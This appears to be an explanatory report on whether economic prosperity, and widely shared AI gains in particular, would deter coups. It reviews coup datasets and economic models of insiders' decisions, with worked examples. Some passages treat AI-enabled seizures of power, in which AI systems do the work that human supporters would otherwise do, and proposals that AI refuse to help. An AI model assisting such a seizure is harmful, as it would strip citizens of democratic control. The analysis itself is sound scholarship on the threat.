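# Economic conditions and coups: would widely shared AI gains deter a seizure of power?

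## What a coup is and why insiders matter

A coup, or coup d'état, is an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of a state's elite to remove its ruler. In a revolution, by contrast, the pressure comes from large numbers of people outside the state, and in a civil war, armed sides fight for control of it. Most coups are bloodless. Social scientists have long debated whether poverty and bad economic years make coups more likely, and whether prosperity prevents them.

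That argument matters to some writers on AI, who fear that AI could help a small group seize a state and hope that shared wealth would deter it. A seizure of power needs the help or inaction of insiders, meaning officers, officials or company staff. If AI made a society very rich and most people received a share, including those with no control over the technology, would insiders be less willing to join a seizure of power?

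### Coups, attempts and takeovers by incumbents

Counting coups requires a stricter definition than the everyday one. Many researchers use the one in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011), which defines a coup as an "illegal and overt" attempt by "the military or other elites within the state apparatus" to remove the sitting chief executive.

Each part of this definition excludes some events. The target must be the chief executive. Military pressure forced out the cabinet of Argentina's President Frondizi in 1959, but Frondizi stayed in office, so the episode does not count. The perpetrators must belong to the state, though they may be civilians and may have foreign backers. The overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 qualifies because Iranians carried it out with CIA support, while the fall of Idi Amin in 1979 does not because the Tanzanian army overthrew him.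 The attempt must be illegal, which excludes ordinary political pressure such as a Thai general's blunt advice to his prime minister in 2008 to step down. It must also be overt, which excludes plots and rumours. Powell and Thyne leave these out partly because newspapers miss many of them and partly because governments invent some to justify repression.

Coup attempts include those that fail. The usual rule is that an attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Under this rule, the 1991 attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev failed because the plotters kept him out of power for only three days. The officers who ended the Taya regime in Mauritania in 2005 succeeded, even though they later held elections and barred members of the military from standing. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is a somewhat arbitrary line, but they prefer it to asking whether the plotters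 got the government they wanted, because nobody can reliably find out what plotters wanted.

Recent events can be hard to classify. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought troops loyal to Niger's military government across the capital, Niamey, for several hours. *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (Salah Ben Hammou, allAfrica, 2026) describes an apparent attempt to seize power, while *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (ABC News, 2026) describes a mutiny by young soldiers. The classification depends on whether the soldiers meant to remove the ruler or only to defy their superiors. Powell and Thyne provisionally recorded it as a coup attempt in their dataset the same day.

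A ruler already in office can also seize power. In July 2021 President Kais Saied of Tunisia froze parliament and dismissed the prime minister, and he later rewrote the constitution to widen his own powers. This is an incumbent takeover, the term Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) use for leaders' expansions of their own power in democracies and autocracies. "Self-coup" is also common, though some scholars, such as Goldsmith (2024), reserve it for abrupt and illegal takeovers and distinguish it from those that proceed by small steps. Coup datasets like Powell and Thyne's exclude incumbent takeovers because the executive is the one seizing power.

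### How common they are

Powell and Thyne count 457 coup attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, or between seven and eight a year. Almost half of them, 227, succeeded. Africa had 169 attempts, the Americas 145, the Middle East 72, Asia 59 and Europe 12. Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s and have become rarer since, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s.

More recent totals support much the same conclusion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) counts more than 490 failed and successful coups since 1950. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, which draws on the same dataset, counts 245 removals of leaders by coup up to 2024.

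A looser definition produces a much larger number. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. It also includes a wider range of initiators, such as rebels. Excluding conspiracies leaves 880 events, of which a little over half succeeded. The choice of dataset therefore heavily affects the number of coups but hardly changes the success rate, which stays near half.

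Incumbent takeovers seem to succeed more often. John Chin and Joe Wright, who maintain another coup dataset, report in an Asia Times article that more than four in five self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders have succeeded. They had found 46 such attempts since 1945, a third of them in the most recent decade. Counts for all regimes are higher and vary with the definition. Goldsmith verifies 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Baturo and Tolstrup, who start in 1918 and include slower expansions of power, count 495 takeovers by 279 leaders.

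Authoritarian leaders who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008 fell most often to coups by regime insiders. The political scientist Svolik examined all such leaders in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* and could establish how 303 of them lost office. Insiders removed 205, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

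The 68 per cent is a share of irregular exits only, so it leaves out dictators who died naturally, lost a vote or handed over to a son. Svolik also counts any forced removal by insiders as a coup, including Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. In Archigos, a dataset of political leaders of all kinds, coups make up more than half of about 145 irregular exits from 1945 to 2015, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. Either way, the main threat of irregular removal for an autocrat comes from people who already work for him.

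### Why a coup needs insiders

Insiders matter because a dictator, as Svolik points out, rarely controls enough resources to hold down a population by himself, so he governs with allies such as generals, party leaders and old elites. Those allies can turn on him. But whoever tries to replace him also needs allies, since one general cannot occupy a capital or run a treasury alone. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia tried to take power and failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

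A coup needs some people to act, such as an officer who gives the order and a unit that moves, but it needs many others only to do nothing, which is often the tempting choice. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh stresses in his book on military coups that people on the spot find it hard to judge whether a coup under way will succeed, and that picking the wrong side is dangerous. An officer therefore has good reason to keep his troops in barracks until the outcome is clear. If enough officers do the same, a fairly small group of plotters may win without persuading anyone else that their cause is good.

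Incumbent takeovers also depend on insiders, but the leader can give them orders through the normal chain of command. Sharan Grewal's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, in the Journal of Democracy, cites Peru in 1992 and Tunisia in 2021 as takeovers in which the military helped, and Guatemala in 1993 as one that failed because the military refused. A Tunisian general defended obeying on the grounds that telling the president his orders were unconstitutional would itself have been meddling in politics.

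Insiders may also split. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, some soldiers refused orders or stalled while others complied, according to GIGA (2025), a German research institute. A delay in mobilising the troops gave lawmakers time to get into parliament and vote the decree down.

Insiders' incomes and prospects are therefore worth studying, at least as long as people rather than AI systems do the work that a seizure of power requires.

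### The decision to join

Economists describe an insider's choice with a rule borrowed from the economics of crime. In the version of Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, a person who wants the best outcome for himself acts if

pB + (1 − p)C > S

Here p is the probability that the coup removes the executive. B, the prize, is the perpetrator's net benefit if it does, which may include office, money or a reversal of policies that hurt him. C is his payoff if the coup fails, which is normally negative because he may be exiled, tortured or executed. S, a label added here, is the value to him of the status quo: his salary, rank, pension and safety if he stays loyal. S is also the opportunity cost of joining, because he puts all of it at risk.

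Take a colonel for whom the status quo is worth 10, a successful coup 30 and a failed one −20. If he thinks the odds are even, joining is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (−20) = 5, which is less than 10, and he stays loyal. If he puts the chance of success at 0.7, joining is worth 21 − 6 = 15, and he joins. Rearranging the rule gives the point at which he switches:

p > (S − C) / (B − C)

For the colonel, that is 30/50, or 0.6. This is his threshold belief, the lowest probability of success at which he prefers the coup.

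Prosperity can affect all three terms in the rule. It can raise S, because an officer with a good salary and a secure pension gives up more by joining a coup. It can raise B, because whoever captures a rich state captures more revenue. It can also change p, for example if a richer country has stronger institutions and citizens who would resist a new regime. The table changes one number at a time for a colonel who initially gives the coup a 0.7 chance of succeeding.

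| Case | S | B | C | Threshold | His belief | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 30 | −20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Joins |
| Better life under the status quo | 20 | 30 | −20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Stays loyal |
| Larger prize | 10 | 40 | −20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Joins |
| Coup less likely to work | 10 | 30 | −20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Stays loyal |

Real prosperity would probably change several of these numbers at once. If S and B both rise, the threshold can rise or fall. With S at 20, it is about 0.67 if B is 40, which is higher than at the start, and 0.5 if B is 60, which is lower. So we can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether wealth deters coups. C also matters, but Gassebner and colleagues tie it mainly to how harshly a regime punishes failed plotters, which has no obvious link to how rich the country is.

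The rule treats p as a given, but p depends on what other insiders do, and each of them is also trying to guess what the rest will do. The rule also describes people who act more accurately than it describes people who stand aside. A colonel who stays in barracks stands to gain less if the coup works, but he also loses less if it fails, since he can say that he was waiting for orders. A higher salary might keep him from joining a plot without getting him to fight one.

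### Level, growth and distribution

"Prosperity" can refer to three different things, and people often conflate them when arguing about coups. The level of income is how much a country produces per person, growth is how fast that amount is changing, and distribution is who receives it.

A country's average income, its growth rate and the way income is distributed can vary independently. A country with an income of $50,000 a head that has not grown for a decade is rich and stagnant. One that starts at $2,000 and grows by 7 per cent a year will double its income in about ten years and still be poor. Either country can have a growth shock, a sudden and usually temporary rise or fall in income. Average income also doesn't show how income is distributed. In a village of ten people with a total income of 100, everyone may have 10, or one person may have 91 and the others 1 each.

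The distinction between income level, growth and inequality matters because each enters the decision rule at a different point. Gassebner and colleagues list low income per head among the signs of weak political institutions, which make it easier for a coup to succeed. They say weak growth helps plotters coordinate and expect success. They place inequality under the prize, reasoning that where it is high, control of the state promises control over resources. They add that a factor may work through more than one part of the rule. Income plainly could, since it also affects what an officer has to lose. But evidence that rich countries have few coups would not show that fast growth prevents them, and evidence about income levels or growth would not show what happens when a government spreads income more widely.

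Benefit-sharing, the proposal to share the wealth AI produces with people outside the group that controls it, is mainly about distribution. But spreading money among citizens is different from paying insiders well. A government could send every household a cheque without raising its colonels' pay, or it could double their pay out of oil revenue and give households nothing. A universal payment changes a colonel's S only by what he and his family receive, which may be small compared with his salary.

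## The case that prosperity deters seizures of power

The best-known argument that wealth deters coups starts from diminishing returns to income, the idea that each extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being than the one before. An extra thousand dollars a year can change a badly paid lieutenant's life but would hardly matter to a rich general. Prison, exile and execution are roughly as bad for both. So as a country grows richer, the money offered for joining a coup should tempt people less, while the dangers should deter them about as much as before.

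Political scientists developed this idea mainly to explain why democracies last in rich countries. Przeworski and Limongi (1997) gave an early version in *Modernization*. They argued that rival political groups can accept election results, which gives each group a share of the national income, or fight for a dictatorship, which is destructive but gives the winner all of it. People who already consume a lot gain little from consuming more, so winning all of the income instead of a share is worth less in a rich country. Przeworski and Limongi also argued that poor countries recover faster from the destruction, so groups there lose less by fighting. Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, reject this second point because a dictator's takings depend on how much the country produces, not on how fast it recovers. By that reasoning, a rich country is more worth seizing, unless diminishing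 returns cancel the difference.

### A poor officer and a rich one

Suppose an officer's well-being equals −1/income. The values are negative, but only the differences between them matter. Doubling a poor officer's income from 1 to 2 raises well-being from −1 to −0.5, a gain of 0.5. Doubling a rich officer's income from 10 to 20 raises well-being from −0.1 to −0.05, a gain of 0.05. The rich officer gains ten times as much money as the poor one but a tenth as much well-being.

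Suppose also that a successful coup doubles the officer's income and that a failed one sends him to prison, a loss of 0.2 on the same scale, whatever he earned before. At even odds, the poor officer expects 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15 and joins, while the rich officer expects 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.075 and stays loyal. Each joins only if he thinks the chance of success is above 0.2 / (gain + 0.2). This threshold rises with income because the gain is smaller for a richer officer.

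| Income | Gain from doubling it | Threshold belief | Threshold belief if the prize is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The last column addresses the possibility that seizing a rich state would bring far more than a doubled salary. Under this formula, well-being approaches zero as income rises but never passes it, so an officer with an income of 10 cannot gain more than 0.1 in well-being, however large the fortune. An officer with an income of 100 would have to be 95 per cent sure of success before risking prison, even for an unlimited fortune.

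The deterrent is stronger still if failure also leaves the officer destitute. If income falls to 0.5, the poor officer loses 1 and the rich officer loses 1.9, because the rich officer starts with a higher income.

This result depends on the formula used for well-being, though. Economists often use the logarithm of income, which also has diminishing returns but gives every doubling the same value, about 0.69. If prison still subtracted 0.2, the poor officer and the rich one would have the same threshold. Wealth deters a gamble on doubling one's income only if each doubling is worth less than the last, which is a stronger claim than that an extra dollar matters less to the rich. In the example, the prize is also only money. An officer who wants to command, or to change his country's religion or borders, may want it just as much on a good salary.

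### What Przeworski assumes

Przeworski's later work relies on more than diminishing returns. *Democracy as an equilibrium* (Przeworski 2005) models political parties that propose ways to redistribute income, see who wins the election, and then either accept the result or start a struggle for dictatorship. In this model, democracy survives in rich societies because the parties have too much to lose by turning against it. *Capitalism, Development, and Democracy* (Przeworski 2004) sets out this reasoning for a capitalist class deciding whether to provoke the army into acting on its behalf.

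In Przeworski's model, capitalists earn a fixed multiple of the average income. Under democracy, the middle-income voter chooses a tax rate and the state divides the revenue equally, losing some of it in the process. Under a friendly dictatorship nobody redistributes, but the military takes a share. The capitalists believe they would do better under the dictatorship, but the military may turn against them, leaving them with only the average income. Przeworski also makes what he calls a "crucial" assumption that defeated capitalists enjoy their income less than they would if they still lived off their property. He justifies this by supposing that they would have to work for a living, so that a factory owner becomes an engineer in his old factory.

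To see what that assumption does, let q be the chance that the military backs the capitalists and y the average income, which is at least 1. Let D be the capitalists' multiple of the average under the dictatorship, E their multiple under democracy, and µ, a number below 1, the fraction of normal enjoyment that defeat leaves them. If well-being is logarithmic, they turn against democracy when

q ln(Dy) + (1 − q) µ ln(y) > ln(Ey)

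which rearranges to

ln(E) < q ln(D) − (1 − q)(1 − µ) ln(y)

Average income appears only in the last term, where it counts against a coup. If µ were 1, that term would be zero and average income would not affect the decision. With logarithms, therefore, higher average income deters a coup only because of the assumption about defeat.

Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the dictatorship would give the capitalists 3 times the average income, the military backs them with probability 0.75, and defeat halves their enjoyment. At an average income of 1, they accept democracy only if it leaves them at least 2.28 times the average. That threshold falls to 1.71 times at an average income of 10, and to 1.28 times at 100. This is why Przeworski concludes that rich democracies can redistribute more than poor ones without provoking the losers. He makes the same argument about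 workers, who settle for less redistribution as average income rises.

The assumption about defeat is more plausible for a coup plotter than for a factory owner. A failed plotter in prison can enjoy little of his income however rich the country is, so he loses more by failing when life outside is better.

According to *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution*, an essay from the American Social Science Research Council, Benhabib and Przeworski (2006) combine diminishing returns with the value people place on democratic freedom. The rich would rather accept some redistribution than lose their freedom, and the poor would rather collect the benefits than attempt a coup that might fail and would take away their freedom even if it succeeded. In the officers' example, suppose that living under a dictatorship makes everyone worse off by 0.1, including the winners. A coup that is certain to succeed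 would still leave the poor officer better off by 0.4 but the rich one worse off by 0.05.

That calculation holds only if the officer's refusal would stop the coup. If the coup would go ahead without him, he loses his freedom either way and may as well take the money. The SSRC essay makes the related criticism that such theories treat "the rich" and "the poor" as if each group could act together, and so overlook how hard it is to get individuals to defend something they all value.

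Prosperity also does not necessarily strengthen political freedom at every income level. *Income and the (Eventual) Rise of Democracy* (Debowicz, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) models citizens who value both goods and political rights and divide their time between work and activism. In the model, higher wages at first reduce political liberties in poor countries.

If diminishing returns make people reluctant to fight over power, they should affect dictators too. Boix and Stokes turned the 1997 story into a formal model, in which growth also makes a dictatorship's ruling faction more willing to hold elections. In Przeworski's model, by contrast, capitalists under a dictatorship compare the share of their income that the generals take with the share that voters would take, and average income does not affect the comparison. Przeworski finds that income does not predict transitions to democracy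 once he allows for a country's past instability, but Boix and Stokes, who extend the data back to the mid-nineteenth century, find that it does. All three agree that democracies are safer in rich countries, and in Przeworski's data, which end in 1999, no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976. If he is right about dictatorships, wealth from AI might protect existing democracies without making existing dictatorships more likely to become democratic.

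### Kingmakers and good years

Gallego and Pitchik (2003), in *An Economic Theory of Leadership Turnover*, explain why prosperity could deter coups without relying on diminishing returns. They model a dictator and a small elite group of "kingmakers" whose cooperation he needs to stay in power. If the kingmakers are exporters, for example, everyone sees the export price in each period, the dictator decides how much to invest in the exporters' trade, and the kingmakers then decide whether to overthrow him. The investment costs him money and raises their profits.

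In this model, a coup always removes the dictator, so the kingmakers worry mainly about who comes next. One of them may take over, but an outsider may instead take over and bring in his own people. Any kingmaker he replaces permanently loses both the profits from the ruler's investment and the chance to become ruler.

Suppose there are four kingmakers, that keeping a place among them is worth 100 in the long run, and that being dictator is worth 400. After a coup, one of the four takes over with probability 0.6, so each has a 0.15 chance of becoming dictator. An outsider takes over with probability 0.4 and replaces each kingmaker with probability 0.5, so each has a 0.2 chance of losing his place. Ignoring the discount for delay, a kingmaker's expected gain from a coup is 0.15 × 300 − 0.2 × 100 = 25. But the upheaval also wipes out his profit for the year, so he wants a coup only if that profit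 would be less than 25. He would want one in a year when he expected to make 15, but not in a year when he expected to make 40.

The dictator can respond to a low export price by investing more. But below some price, buying the kingmakers' loyalty costs him more than it is worth, so he invests nothing and they overthrow him. Coups therefore happen only when export prices, investment and the kingmakers' profits are all low. Gallego and Pitchik say this fits earlier statistical work, including a 1990 article in which Londregan and Poole linked higher output to fewer coups.

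The model supports a narrower claim than Przeworski's. Its payoffs are sums of money, so multiplying them all by ten changes nobody's decision. The coup then offers 250, which the kingmaker compares with a profit of 400 or 150. A good year protects the dictator because profits are high compared with what a coup offers in later years. In the model, a country being rich every year gives him no such protection, unless wealth also changes a kingmaker's odds of losing his place. Those odds greatly affect what a coup offers. If an outsider always replaced the old kingmakers, each would have a 0.4 chance of losing his place, and the coup would offer only 5.

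This suggests that shared benefits deter insiders only if a coup would put those benefits at risk. For example, an engineer with a lasting share in an AI company's profits has something to lose if a new regime could cancel that share. A monthly payment to citizens adds no deterrent if it would continue under any government.

### Sharing AI's wealth

*How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, applies diminishing returns to competition between countries over AI. The United States might promise to respect China's sovereignty and to share power and benefits after it develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. China might then let the United States develop it alone, since the promise would guarantee China a fairly good outcome and spare it the risk of losing a race. MacAskill argues that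 the promise would also serve American interests, because a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of getting all of it.

The two options yield the same amount on average. Someone who values every slice equally has no reason to prefer the certain share, so MacAskill's preference rests wholly on diminishing returns, which are also why the size of the pie matters. If a country already has an income of 1 and its well-being is −1/income, it should turn down the certain 80 per cent of a pie worth 1 only if its chance of winning the whole pie is above 89 per cent. For a pie worth 100, that chance would have to be above 99.7 per cent. Without diminishing returns, the threshold would be 80 per cent for both pies.

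Governments may not think like this, because their leaders may care more about staying ahead of a rival than about how much their citizens consume. A rival with a fifth of a very large pie could look like a threat to them. MacAskill himself says the bargain depends on credible promises and on each side being able to check that the other complies.

MacAskill is less clear about whether sharing AI gains would prevent coups. His short summary of Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* lists "credible benefit-sharing" among the remedies for AI-enabled coups, in which AI systems do work that would otherwise need human supporters. The full essay recommends benefit-sharing for a different reason: other countries would feel less need to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. To prevent coups, it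 proposes controls on AI systems and on who can use them. For instance, it says AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and armed forces should buy their AI from several suppliers.

The pie argument can still apply to insiders. An official in a rich and generous society already has something like the certain share. Joining a plot would give him a chance of much more, but also some chance of prison. On the −1/income scale, he should refuse unless he is nearly certain that the coup will work. But a plotter with much better AI than anyone else might be able to offer him near certainty.

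### Having enough and being afraid

Some people go further and argue that if AI made everyone rich enough, people's selfish wants would be nearly satisfied, and they would gain almost nothing by helping their own faction seize everything. They point to Norway, which was already a democracy when it began to earn large sums from oil and did not become noticeably more authoritarian. They expect that Norway would stay a democracy even if natural resources came to supply 95 per cent of its income, and that it would share the money widely enough for its poorest tenth to live better than the richest tenth of any large Western country does today.

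Norway is only one case, and oil has never supplied close to 95 per cent of its income. Nigeria's experience with oil has been much worse, but Nigeria was not a rich democracy when its oil income began, so it does not test the same claim.

The SSRC essay argues that democracy is safer when politicians who lose office have somewhere attractive to go. After losing the presidency in 1980, Jimmy Carter could sit on company boards, write books or start a foundation. In a country that depends on a single export, losing control of the state can mean losing one's livelihood, so the essay suggests that a diversified economy may matter more than a high average income. Norway, for example, had other industries besides oil. An economy in which superintelligent labour did more than 99 per cent of the work, which MacAskill considers plausible, might look more like the single-export countries, however rich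 it was.

The main reply to the Norway argument is that a faction may seize power because it fears that a rival will otherwise do so and destroy it, and prosperity does not remove that fear. Conflicts over identity are especially likely to seem like matters of survival. AI could also make the fear more reasonable, because a rival that no longer depended on other people's labour would be less vulnerable to a popular revolt or to workers sabotaging its supplies.

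In the officers' example, fear can outweigh most of the effect of wealth. Take the officer with an income of 10, for whom success is worth 0.05 and prison costs 0.2. Suppose he thinks that if he stays loyal, there is a chance f that a rival faction will take over and imprison him anyway. With p as the chance that his own side's coup succeeds, he joins if

0.05p − 0.2(1 − p) > −0.2f

or, more simply, if p > 0.8(1 − f). Without fear, his threshold is 0.8. If he thinks the rivals are as likely as not to take over, it drops to 0.4, and he may join a coup that he expects to fail. Making him richer barely helps. Even if he had so much that the prize was worth nothing to him, his threshold would be 1 − f, or 0.5.

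Sharing wealth could reduce this kind of fear if it made losing less dangerous. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued in 1960, in a passage the SSRC essay quotes, that people find it easier to let the other side govern when the country is rich enough for redistribution to make little difference to them. That would not be enough for the frightened officer, who expects to lose his freedom as well as his money. He would have to believe that a rival faction in power would let him keep both.

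## The case that prosperity raises the prize as much as the cost

Wealth gives a plotter more to lose but also more to take. If it raises both in the same proportion, it should not affect his choice. Many economic models of conflict have this implication, because richer people in them give up more when they fight instead of working, but there is also more for them to seize. iiG's *Mutual Fears and Civil War*, an outline of a research project on poverty and war, calls these models "income-neutral".

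*Civil War*, a survey of the economics of the subject by Blattman and Miguel (2010), gives an example from the political scientist James Fearon. If a state gets all its revenue by taxing its citizens' incomes, doubling every income doubles both what a rebel could earn in peace and what he would capture by winning, so the amount of fighting may not change.

### Lasting growth and temporary slumps

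Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, and civil wars tend to start after bad years. *Economic Shocks and Civil War* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2009) uses a formal model to show that a common explanation for both facts, that the poor have little to lose by fighting, explains only why wars follow bad years. Lasting growth raises both what fighters give up and what they can capture, so the two effects can cancel out. A temporary slump lowers what they give up that year but hardly changes the value of controlling the country for decades afterwards.

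Blattman and Miguel report the model's condition for peace. With the symbols slightly changed, it is

θ[1 − 2P(1 − c)] ≥ δ(PV − W)

θ is income this year, P is a group's chance of winning if it fights, and c is the share of the year's output that a war destroys. V is the future value of having won, W is the future value of continued peace, and δ is the weight people give to next year compared with this one. The left side is what a group gives up this year by attacking, and the right side is what it expects to gain later.

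Suppose two groups each earn 100 in a normal year. A group that attacks wins with probability 0.52. The war destroys half of that year's output, and the winner takes the rest, along with both groups' incomes in every later year. Each group values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, so a peaceful future is worth 1,000 to each group and a future with both groups' incomes is worth 2,000. Attacking in a normal year brings in an expected 0.52 × 100 = 52 instead of 100, a loss of 48. The expected gain afterwards is 0.9 × (0.52 × 2,000 − 1,000) = 36, so neither group attacks. If a drought cuts both incomes to 70 for one year, the loss from attacking is only 33.6 and the later gain is still 36, so attacking is worthwhile.

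In a country ten times as rich, all these amounts are ten times as large, so war is still unprofitable in a normal year and profitable when income falls by 30 per cent.

In this example, a boom that everyone expects can make war more attractive. If both groups expect their incomes to double next year and stay there, attacking still costs 48 this year but the expected gain rises to 72, so war pays even in an ordinary year. Blattman and Miguel list the opposite prediction from this line of work, that expected growth should reduce the risk of war today. That could happen if war would spoil the growth, for instance by driving investors away, because victory would then be worth little more than before while peace would be worth much more. For a country that expects AI to make it rich, a lot would depend on whether the data centres would keep producing for whoever seized them.

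Fear makes slumps even more dangerous. In the fuller version of the model, neither group knows exactly how bad the economy is, and the one that strikes first has an advantage. A group that would rather keep the peace may therefore attack because it suspects the other is about to. In an earlier working paper, *Mutual fear and civil war* (2008), the same two economists treat mobilisation as a way to both seize resources and protect oneself.

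All of this is about civil war, and some of it does not apply to coups. A civil war takes people away from farms and workshops, and it may destroy much of a year's output. A coup can be over in a day, and the officers who join it are already paid to carry arms. If the fighting in the example destroyed nothing, attacking would be worthwhile in any year unless failure brought further punishment. A slump also lowers an officer's opportunity cost only if it reduces his pay or pension, and governments in trouble may protect soldiers' pay first.

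The comparison between a cost that falls mostly this year and a prize that lasts also applies to coups. Gallego and Pitchik's kingmaker model of coups has much the same structure and also finds that a good year protects the ruler but permanent wealth does not. Blattman and Miguel, who leave coups out of their survey for lack of space, complain that researchers have mostly assumed, without demonstrating it, that civil wars differ from other kinds of political instability.

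### When income drops out of the decision

The same cancellation can occur in one insider's choice. Take an officer with income y. If a coup succeeds, he gets k times as much, and if it fails, his income falls to a fraction f of what it was. If his well-being is simply his income, he joins when

pky + (1 − p)fy > y

Every term contains y, so dividing by it gives a threshold belief that does not depend on how rich he is:

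p > (1 − f) / (k − f)

If well-being is the logarithm of income, ln(ky) equals ln(k) + ln(y), so ln(y) appears on both sides and drops out:

p > −ln(f) / (ln(k) − ln(f))

Suppose success triples the officer's income and failure halves it. A coup then raises his expected well-being if its chance of success is above 0.20, assuming well-being is proportional to income, or above 0.39, assuming it is logarithmic in income. These thresholds are the same whether he earns $10,000 a year or $10 million.

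This result can still hold when returns diminish faster than the logarithm. On the −1/income scale from the earlier example of the two officers, the threshold is 0.60 at every income. A rich officer gains less well-being than a poor one from tripling his income, but he also loses less from halving it.

The result holds unless failure also brings a non-monetary loss that stays the same however rich the officer is, such as years in prison. The next table adds a loss of 0.2 to the cost of failure. Because 0.2 means something different on each scale, only the change from left to right matters.

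| Well-being equals | Threshold without prison, any income | With prison, income 1 | With prison, income 10 | With prison, income 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Logarithm of income | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| −1/income | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Of the three scales, wealth deters the officer only when well-being is measured as −1/income. If well-being equals income, wealth makes him slightly more willing to join, because the prize grows and the prison sentence doesn't. If well-being is the logarithm of income, wealth makes no difference. So the argument that prosperity deters coups holds only if plotters face a fixed non-monetary risk and the benefit of extra income diminishes faster than it does on a logarithmic scale.

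The argument also holds only if k stays roughly the same as the country grows, which depends on where the growth comes from. Blattman and Miguel describe a model by Dal Bó and Dal Bó in which growth in industries that employ many people raises wages, so people give up more by fighting. Growth in industries that rely mainly on capital makes the state more valuable to control without raising wages. The evidence on civil conflict fits this fairly well. *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone 2025) finds that higher farm prices made civil wars less likely, and it cites a review of earlier studies that links higher oil and gas prices to more conflict.

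AI that replaced workers would be an extreme case of growth from capital. National income could rise sharply while a colonel's salary stayed the same, unless the government chose to raise it. If a successful coup would multiply his income by 10 instead of 3, the minimum chance of success that would make a coup worthwhile for him would fall from 0.39 to 0.23. This assumes that his well-being rises with the logarithm of his income and that he wouldn't go to prison if the coup failed.

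### Would returns diminish fast enough?

Nobody has measured well-being at the incomes that advanced AI might produce, and people who write about AI disagree about how well-being would change at those incomes. Some who expect AI to satisfy nearly all selfish wants think the returns to income already diminish faster than logarithmically. Their reason is that most people believe going from $10,000 to $20,000 a year improves a life more than going from $1 billion to $2 billion, while the two steps would be equal on a logarithmic scale.

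Others think that wellbeing does rise roughly with the logarithm of spending, but that this still leaves people a lot to fight over. On a scale that puts someone who spends a dollar a day at zero, someone who spends $1,000 a day is at about 7, and someone who owned a galaxy and could spend 10³⁰ dollars a day would be at about 69. All three would gain equally from doubling their spending. People in rich countries already treat losing half their income as a terrible sacrifice, even though they would still be well off by historical standards.

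As people get richer, each extra dollar does less for them, but new technology can make each dollar do more than it used to by creating new things to buy. No sum would have bought a smartphone in 1990, for example. For a coup, this matters mainly if the prize would buy things that a loyal officer could not afford. A treatment that slowed ageing would give an officer a reason to plot if only the rulers could get it, but not if every officer could pay for it.

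Some people's ambitions may never be satisfied, like those of the officer who wants to command. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays about AI that replaces human labour, grants that abundance could keep people comfortable through much turmoil. But it argues that greed and competition have no "intrinsic stopping point", and notes that geopolitical tension has recently risen at a time of record wealth.

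That example is about rival governments, so it is weak evidence about whether a well-paid major would risk prison for a bigger house, and the claim about billionaires is only a guess. Both sides could be right about different people. Abundance might satisfy most of the insiders a plot needs to recruit, but the people who start plots are likely to be those it does not satisfy.

### Coups to escape redistribution

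The elite may also want power in order to keep what it already has. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, model a society with a poor majority and a rich elite. As in Przeworski's model, voters in a democracy use taxes to redistribute income. The elite can end democracy with a coup, which always succeeds if enough of its members take part but disrupts the economy for one period. Leaving out some detail, the coup pays if

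F + T > (1 − φ)Y

Y is the elite's income this year, and φ is the share of it that would survive the disruption. T is what the elite would otherwise lose to redistribution this year, and F is the present value of the lower taxes that come from holding power afterwards.

Suppose a coup destroys half of the elite's income for the year and saves it 30 in future taxes, and ignore this year's taxes. At an income of 100, the coup costs the elite 50, which is more than it saves. If a slump cuts the elite's income to 40, the coup costs only 20 and leaves it better off. The elite becomes willing to act when its income falls below 60.

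Voters can try to prevent the coup by cutting taxes during the slump, and in some versions of the model that is enough. But in this example the elite wants to escape 30 in future taxes, which a tax cut limited to the slump would not reduce. The elite would have to believe that voters will keep taxes low after the danger has passed, when voters no longer have a reason to. If voters could bind themselves to take less than 20, the elite would not stage a coup and everyone would avoid the disruption. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that a constitutional limit on taxes might do this, and they point out that the United States had such restrictions on income tax until 1913. A constitutional amendment then removed them, so such a promise can be broken.

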